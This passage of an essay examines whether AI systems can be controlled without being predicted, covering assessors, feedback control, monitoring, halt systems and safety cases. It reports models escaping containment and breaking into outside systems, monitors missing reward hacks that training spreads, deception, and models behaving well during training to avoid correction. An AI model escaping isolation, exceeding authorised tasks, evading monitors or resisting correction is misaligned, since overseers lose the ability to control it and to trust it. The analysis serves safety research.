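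The most capable models also gave the most consistent answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra answered each question four times, it would give a mixture of right and wrong answers on fewer than 1 per cent of the questions, compared with 31 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model in the test. Astra makes few errors, and it repeats almost all of them when asked again, like the consistent model in the table. This agrees with the Qwen3 results on easy questions and means that greater capability has made elementary actions more predictable.

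More reasoning usually helped as well. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35 to 68 per cent on the 16-answer measure and Gemini 4 Carbon from 63 to 81 per cent, though two other Gemini models did not change noticeably. The gains came mainly on text and symbols. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects, which made up 73 per cent of wrong answers.

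A repeatable error is easy to predict only for someone who has tested that exact question. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one question was only a weak sign that it would fail the others in the same family of questions. When one of the 12 best models made errors in a family, they were usually all on just one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. The 18 models got that question wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but made only 11 errors in 324 attempts at the other three.

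Another model's failure therefore helped predict where a model would fail, while human intuition predicted failures poorly. The kinds of question that were hardest for people tended to be the easiest for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, which was among the models' weakest tasks.

The test includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so these figures are not everyday error rates. The human volunteers, working without tools, correctly answered 91 per cent of the original questions, one from each family, which is below the best models' score on a single try.

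### Predicting success question by question

To judge whether to trust a model's next answer, a user needs more than its average score. Researchers therefore build "assessors", programs that estimate the chance that a given model will succeed on a given question before it tries. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) traces the idea to a 2022 paper by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. It also describes work in which small language models predicted the successes of larger ones on some tasks, but notes that assessors have had trouble with unfamiliar kinds of question. *PredictaBoard* (2025) introduced a standard test of this problem. It trains assessors on one collection of questions, then checks them on new questions from that collection and on a different collection.

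Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to solve it by describing questions in terms that apply to any task. Their method, ADeLe, works as follows:

1. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding of other minds. A rating of 0 means that the question doesn't need the ability at all, and 5 or more means that it needs a great deal.
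2. The model under study answers thousands of rated questions. Its ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.
3. An assessor learns from these results to estimate the chance of success from a question's ratings.

For example, a puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic. A model with an ability of 2 on the first scale would probably fail it, however good it was at arithmetic. The scales also cover things that make a question harder without requiring more skill. For instance, a question with ten easy sums requires no more mathematical skill than a question with one, but it gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

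Zhou and colleagues applied this to 15 models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Their assessors predicted success better than alternatives that worked directly from the question text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the work written after it appeared in *Nature*, gives a prediction accuracy of about 88 per cent on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B.

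Whether 88 per cent accuracy is good depends on how often the model succeeds. If a model gets 60 per cent of questions right, an assessor that always predicts success will be right 60 per cent of the time, so 88 per cent would be a large improvement. If a model gets 97 per cent right, always predicting success is 97 per cent accurate but identifies none of the failures. As models improve, the assessor's main task becomes identifying rare errors.

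Humanity's First Exam suggests that this will be difficult. The four questions in each family make the same demands, so an assessor that relied on ratings like these would give them nearly the same forecast. Yet models often fail one and pass the other three. ADeLe's questions are also text-only, while most of the exam's failures involved images. An assessor could perhaps do better by also checking which questions other models had failed.

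Predicting whether a model will succeed also doesn't always tell us what it will do. If a question has a single right answer, a confident forecast of success is also a forecast of what the model will write, even if the forecaster doesn't know the answer. But an agent repairing a program or negotiating a contract can succeed in many ways and fail in many more, so knowing its chance of success doesn't help much in predicting its actions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds on ADeLe to measure propensities, which are what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. For example, the owner of an agent that can delete a company's files would want to know whether it is likely to do so.

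## Can a system be controlled without being predicted?

A thermostat keeps a room near 20°C without forecasting the weather. It measures the temperature, turns the heating up if the room is too cold or down if it is too warm, and measures again. Engineers call this feedback. The controller responds to the error it measures, whatever caused it. The thermostat is therefore a counterexample to the fifth premise, that nobody can control an unpredictable system.

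Suppose the weather can change a room's temperature by up to 1°C every ten minutes, and the thermostat corrects half of the measured gap in the same time. Each new gap is then at most half the old one plus 1°C. A gap of 6°C shrinks to at most 4°C, then 3°C, then 2.5°C, approaching a limit of 2°C. In general, if the weather adds at most *d* per step and the thermostat corrects a fraction *k* of the gap, the limit is *d*/*k*. The designer can guarantee this limit without a weather forecast, but needs to know the most the weather can change the temperature in one step.

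Feedback also depends on up-to-date information. A thermostat that corrects the whole gap in each step removes a 2°C gap in one step if its readings are current. If every reading is one step old, the gap cycles through 2, 2, 0, −2, −2 and 0°C forever, because the thermostat keeps responding to the previous gap instead of the current one.

### Holding a chaotic system in place

Chaotic systems look much harder to control, because small errors grow. But Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed that small, well-timed nudges can make a chaotic system repeat a chosen pattern. Chaotic motion typically passes close to infinitely many repeating patterns, called periodic orbits. These are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point, so the system never stays on one by itself. The method has five steps:

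1. Record the system's behaviour and find some of these orbits in the record.
2. Choose the orbit that gives the best performance.
3. Measure how quickly the system moves away from that orbit, and how a small change in one adjustable setting shifts it.
4. Wait until the system happens to come close to the orbit.
5. Adjust the setting slightly so that the system moves back towards the orbit, and repeat this whenever it drifts.

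The logistic map, *x* → *rx*(1 − *x*) with *r* = 4, is an example. The value 0.75 leads back to itself, but 0.751 leads to 0.748 and then 0.754, so the gap from 0.75 doubles at each step. If a controller raises *r* to 4.0107 for one step when *x* is 0.751, the next value is 0.74999. The change needed in *r* is about 10.7 times the gap. A controller that can change *r* by at most 0.05 must wait until *x* is within 0.0047 of 0.75, which happens about once in 145 steps. Halving the largest allowed change doubles the average wait.

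Ott and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they simulated a chaotic system with two variables. When they added random disturbances, small ones did no harm, but an occasional large one threw the system off its orbit, and it wandered chaotically until it came close to the orbit again. Later in 1990, experimenters used the method on a physical system and switched it between two orbits at will.

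The method uses prediction, but only one step ahead and only near the chosen orbit. The controller can learn what it needs from measurements, without the system's equations. It must predict further ahead if the system changes at least as fast as it can respond. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) describes how to control such systems by calculating each nudge one or more cycles in advance. In the logistic example, every extra cycle doubles the measurement error. A controller that measures *x* to within 0.00001 could work about eight cycles ahead before the error became too large for its nudges to correct.

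The fifth premise is therefore false as a general rule, even for chaotic systems. *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems* (Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues) extended the method to systems with more variables. The method is unlikely to work on an AI agent, because it requires a system that keeps returning to the behaviour its owners want and does no harm while they wait. An agent working on a long project may never return to an earlier situation, and it can do damage in the meantime.

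### What does a regulator have to know?

Two results from cybernetics seem to support the fifth premise. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated the law of requisite variety, often summarised as "only variety can destroy variety". Suppose a controller faces *D* possible disturbances and has *R* possible responses, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Then the controller cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. With 12 disturbances and four responses, for example, it must use at least one response for three or more disturbances, so there are at least three possible outcomes. To guarantee a single outcome, it would need 12 responses.

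An advanced AI system can act in far more ways than its overseers can respond, but a single response, switching it off, is enough to control it as long as it has not yet done any harm. The law doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes, and switching off a program stops it whatever it was doing.

Overseers need a wider range of responses to stop harmful actions while letting useful ones continue. But they still only have to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, which takes much less information than predicting exactly what the system will do.

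The second result is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. It involves three variables: the state of the system *S*, which is random, the regulator's response *R*, and the outcome *Z*, which depends only on *S* and *R*. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

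Here *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state, so *R* = *h*(*S*) for some function *h*.

To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator chooses at random between two responses. If they lead to different outcomes, always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. If they lead to the same outcome, the random choice achieves nothing, and the simplest regulator omits it.

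The good regulator theorem is much weaker than its paper's title suggests. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* points out that a regulator can satisfy the theorem by responding identically to every state, and few people would call such a regulator a model of anything. A locked door, for example, keeps a room empty whoever tries the handle. The theorem also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, and it concerns the present state, so it doesn't require forecasting. It counts a regulator as good for keeping the outcome's entropy low, even if the outcome itself is bad, so a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 177°C would count as good.

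Conant and Ashby also distinguish between responding to errors and responding to their causes. A centre in a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat once the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin detect cold air earlier, so the body can respond before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby argue that a regulator that responds only to errors can never remove them completely, while one that responds to causes may be able to. An AI developer who waits for misbehaviour is responding to errors. Measuring which training pressures spread a trait, as Trait Selection Decomposition attempts to do, would let the developer respond to causes.

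### When can feedback replace prediction?

The ways in which a thermostat can fail show what feedback requires:

- Someone hangs a coat over the sensor. The controller has to be able to observe the behaviour that matters.
- A pipe freezes before the heating has warmed the room. Correction has to be faster than harm.
- The pipe bursts, and warming the room doesn't mend it. Errors have to be recoverable.
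- A tenant who wants more heat holds ice against the sensor. The system must not work against the correction.

If all four conditions hold, people can keep a system within limits without predicting its actions. If any condition fails, they need either to predict its actions or to have a safeguard that works in advance. Advanced AI systems meet each condition only partly.

Developers can already monitor their models in detail. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that examine a model's internal activity at every token. The detectors pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers.

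In an earlier test, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved while working for OpenAI staff. A new monitor that could pause a session caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. But someone had already noticed the misbehaviour in these cases, so the test is weak evidence about misbehaviour that nobody has noticed. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning also showed that training can remove the signs a monitor relies on.

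### Wiener's worry about speed

Wiener described human control as feedback and saw that it could fail even if people had the power to intervene. He compared this failure to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient may have healthy muscles but can't stand up, because the body doesn't sense its own position. Similarly, the owners of a fast machine may have an off switch but realize too late that they should use it.

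In September 2026, an OpenAI research model in a training environment that was supposed to be offline gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff did not stop the run manually until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

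In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's new safeguards, including a central halt system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the halt system itself breaks down. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Monitors can also stop a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet.

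The 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to stop the model. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something concerning. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. An hour could therefore pass between the finding and the decision to stop, about 100 times as long as the halt takes.

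Suppose a harm doubles every ten minutes. It grows by 4 per cent in 35 seconds, 64-fold in an hour, and more than 100,000-fold in 168 minutes, the total time taken by the alert, acknowledgement and shutdown in September. Nothing in the September incident grew like this, but a computer worm or a team of self-copying agents might.

Large teams of agents also do a lot in a short time. OpenAI mentions assembling 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent took one action a minute, the team would take nearly 6,000 actions in 35 seconds and 600,000 in an hour. Automatic stopping avoids the delay of waiting for a human decision, but only for dangers its designers have set it to detect.

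### Mistakes that people can't undo

Engineers can recover from many errors in AI development by returning to an earlier checkpoint or discarding the model, as OpenAI decided to do with the model involved in the September incident. But nobody can recall stolen data, or a model's weights once strangers have downloaded them.

In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and then strengthened its requirements for training, testing and release. Feedback worked here only because the first serious error was small enough to learn from. If a single error could cause a catastrophe, developers would have to prevent it the first time.

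### A system that adapts to its controller

Unlike the weather, which doesn't adapt to a thermostat, a model in training can adapt to its monitor, even without any plan to deceive it. If training penalises the cheating that the monitor catches, the kinds it misses gain an advantage and spread, as silent hacks did in Google's run. A monitor that at first missed 1 per cent of attempts to cheat could end up missing almost all of them, even if nobody changed it.

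A more capable model might also resist correction deliberately. OpenAI has reported that, during training, one of its internal models sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. A model could reason this way to help its developers, so the reasoning isn't itself resistance. But it would also let a model that disagreed with its training behave well just to avoid being changed. The developers would then learn how the model behaves during training, but it might behave differently later.

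Resistance to correction is the most serious limit on control by feedback, because it can undermine the other conditions. A system that resists correction may hide what it does, act before anyone can stop it, or choose actions that nobody can reverse. Whether people can rely on feedback therefore depends partly on how well they can predict the system's traits.

### Limits instead of exact forecasts

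An engineer can work out how much weight a bridge can carry without predicting which lorries will cross it. AI developers likewise need limits on behaviour more than forecasts of single actions. A bank may not need to know how its AI customer-service agent will answer each question if the agent can't transfer money without permission.

Developers can set such a limit by restricting what a system can reach. They then need to predict how well the barrier works, which is often easier than predicting the model's behavior. But the July incident showed that this prediction can also be wrong. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI concluded from it that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. The company now combines isolation with monitoring, safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions, and alignment training. During research it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it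 doesn't yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm. Once employees and then the public use a model for real work, isolation gives less protection and the model's own traits matter more.

Another way is to measure what a model can do and apply stricter rules above a certain level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two such levels. OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, and it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

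Developers can use a threshold without predicting what a model will do with its abilities, but they need a good estimate of those abilities. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that no small team of testers can bring out a model's abilities as fully as the whole internet will after release, so developers should set their thresholds low enough to leave a margin. Users also make far more attempts than testers do, so rare successes are more likely to occur.

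A margin helps only if the model's ability doesn't jump past it between two tests. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. His doubt is reasonable because forecasts of new abilities are still poor. Testing more often during training would reduce how long a jump could go unnoticed, but it wouldn't give advance warning.

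Tests can also show that a model's traits are unacceptable. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI could decide against releasing it without predicting any particular lie. This is good evidence that tests can find bad tendencies before release, but it doesn't show how many they miss.

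### Safety cases

A safety case combines these pieces of evidence into a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI aspires to make these documents full safety cases, but says that aviation's rigour is difficult to match because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

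How much protection several safeguards give together depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a safety case relies on three safeguards, each of which fails in one dangerous episode out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in only one episode out of a million. But if a shared weakness disables all three in one episode out of 1,000, the combined failure rate is about 1,000 times higher than an estimate that assumes independence.

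Engineers can learn about shared weaknesses from simulated attacks and past failures, but a more capable model may find new ones. Evidence from earlier models therefore becomes somewhat less useful each time capability rises. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that progress has already outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as risks now emerge during development.

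### Does creativity require giving up control?

Limiting a system may also make it less creative. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes this tension between control and creativity in open-ended systems. These systems are meant to keep inventing new things, as biological evolution does, instead of working towards one fixed goal. People want such a system because it may produce things they could not have imagined, but for the same reason they can't list all the harmful inventions in advance and forbid them.

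Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind later defined open-endedness more precisely in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They call a system open-ended for a particular observer if its products are both novel and learnable. Products are novel if an observer who stops learning gets worse at predicting later ones, and learnable if seeing more of the system's history improves the observer's predictions. People can't predict an open-ended system far ahead, but they can continue to learn from its products if they keep studying it. If the products became too strange for people to learn from, the system would no longer be open-ended for them.

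A controller that keeps up with a system could still react too slowly to prevent harm, as Wiener worried. In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025), Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues argued that open-ended systems are hard to keep aligned, predictable and under control because they change over time, and that researchers have paid too little attention to the risks.

The trade-off is much milder when people can check a system's output before they use it. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem could search in ways nobody foresaw, because the proof checker rejected every invalid step. But a checker offers no protection if the search itself does harm, for example if an agent breaks into another computer to find an answer. When the search could do harm, people also have to rely on the agent's traits.

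### Can developers train in the traits they want?

*OpenAI新论文* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning could spread good traits as well as bad ones. The team wrote realistic conversations in 12 fields, including medicine, education and law, and used them to train and test 15 beneficial traits. One of these was corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. In one example, a user wants to write an article about treating Crohn's disease with curcumin but can't find a clinical study that the model mentioned earlier. To answer well, the model has to withdraw the claim instead of inventing another reference.

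*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's results showed broad improvements on several tests of alignment. The team trained one model on 95 per cent ordinary reinforcement-learning data and 5 per cent trait data, and a comparison model on ordinary data alone, using the same amount of computing. These improvements matter for control because a model that accepts correction is easier to govern by feedback, even when nobody can predict what it will do next.

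Samyani and Jozdien tried to reproduce the main results with open models and their own training data, since OpenAI had not released the details of its data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for 100 steps with 512 rollouts per step. Its beneficial traits improved in fields the training had left out, and it scored better on separate alignment tests. It also became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a harmful character.

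The effect was much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough for these models, or that newer models had less room to improve. If the data were the problem, developers may need better examples as their models advance. If the newer models already behaved well on these tests, the weak results are less worrying, but researchers will need harder tests to tell whether the training still helps.
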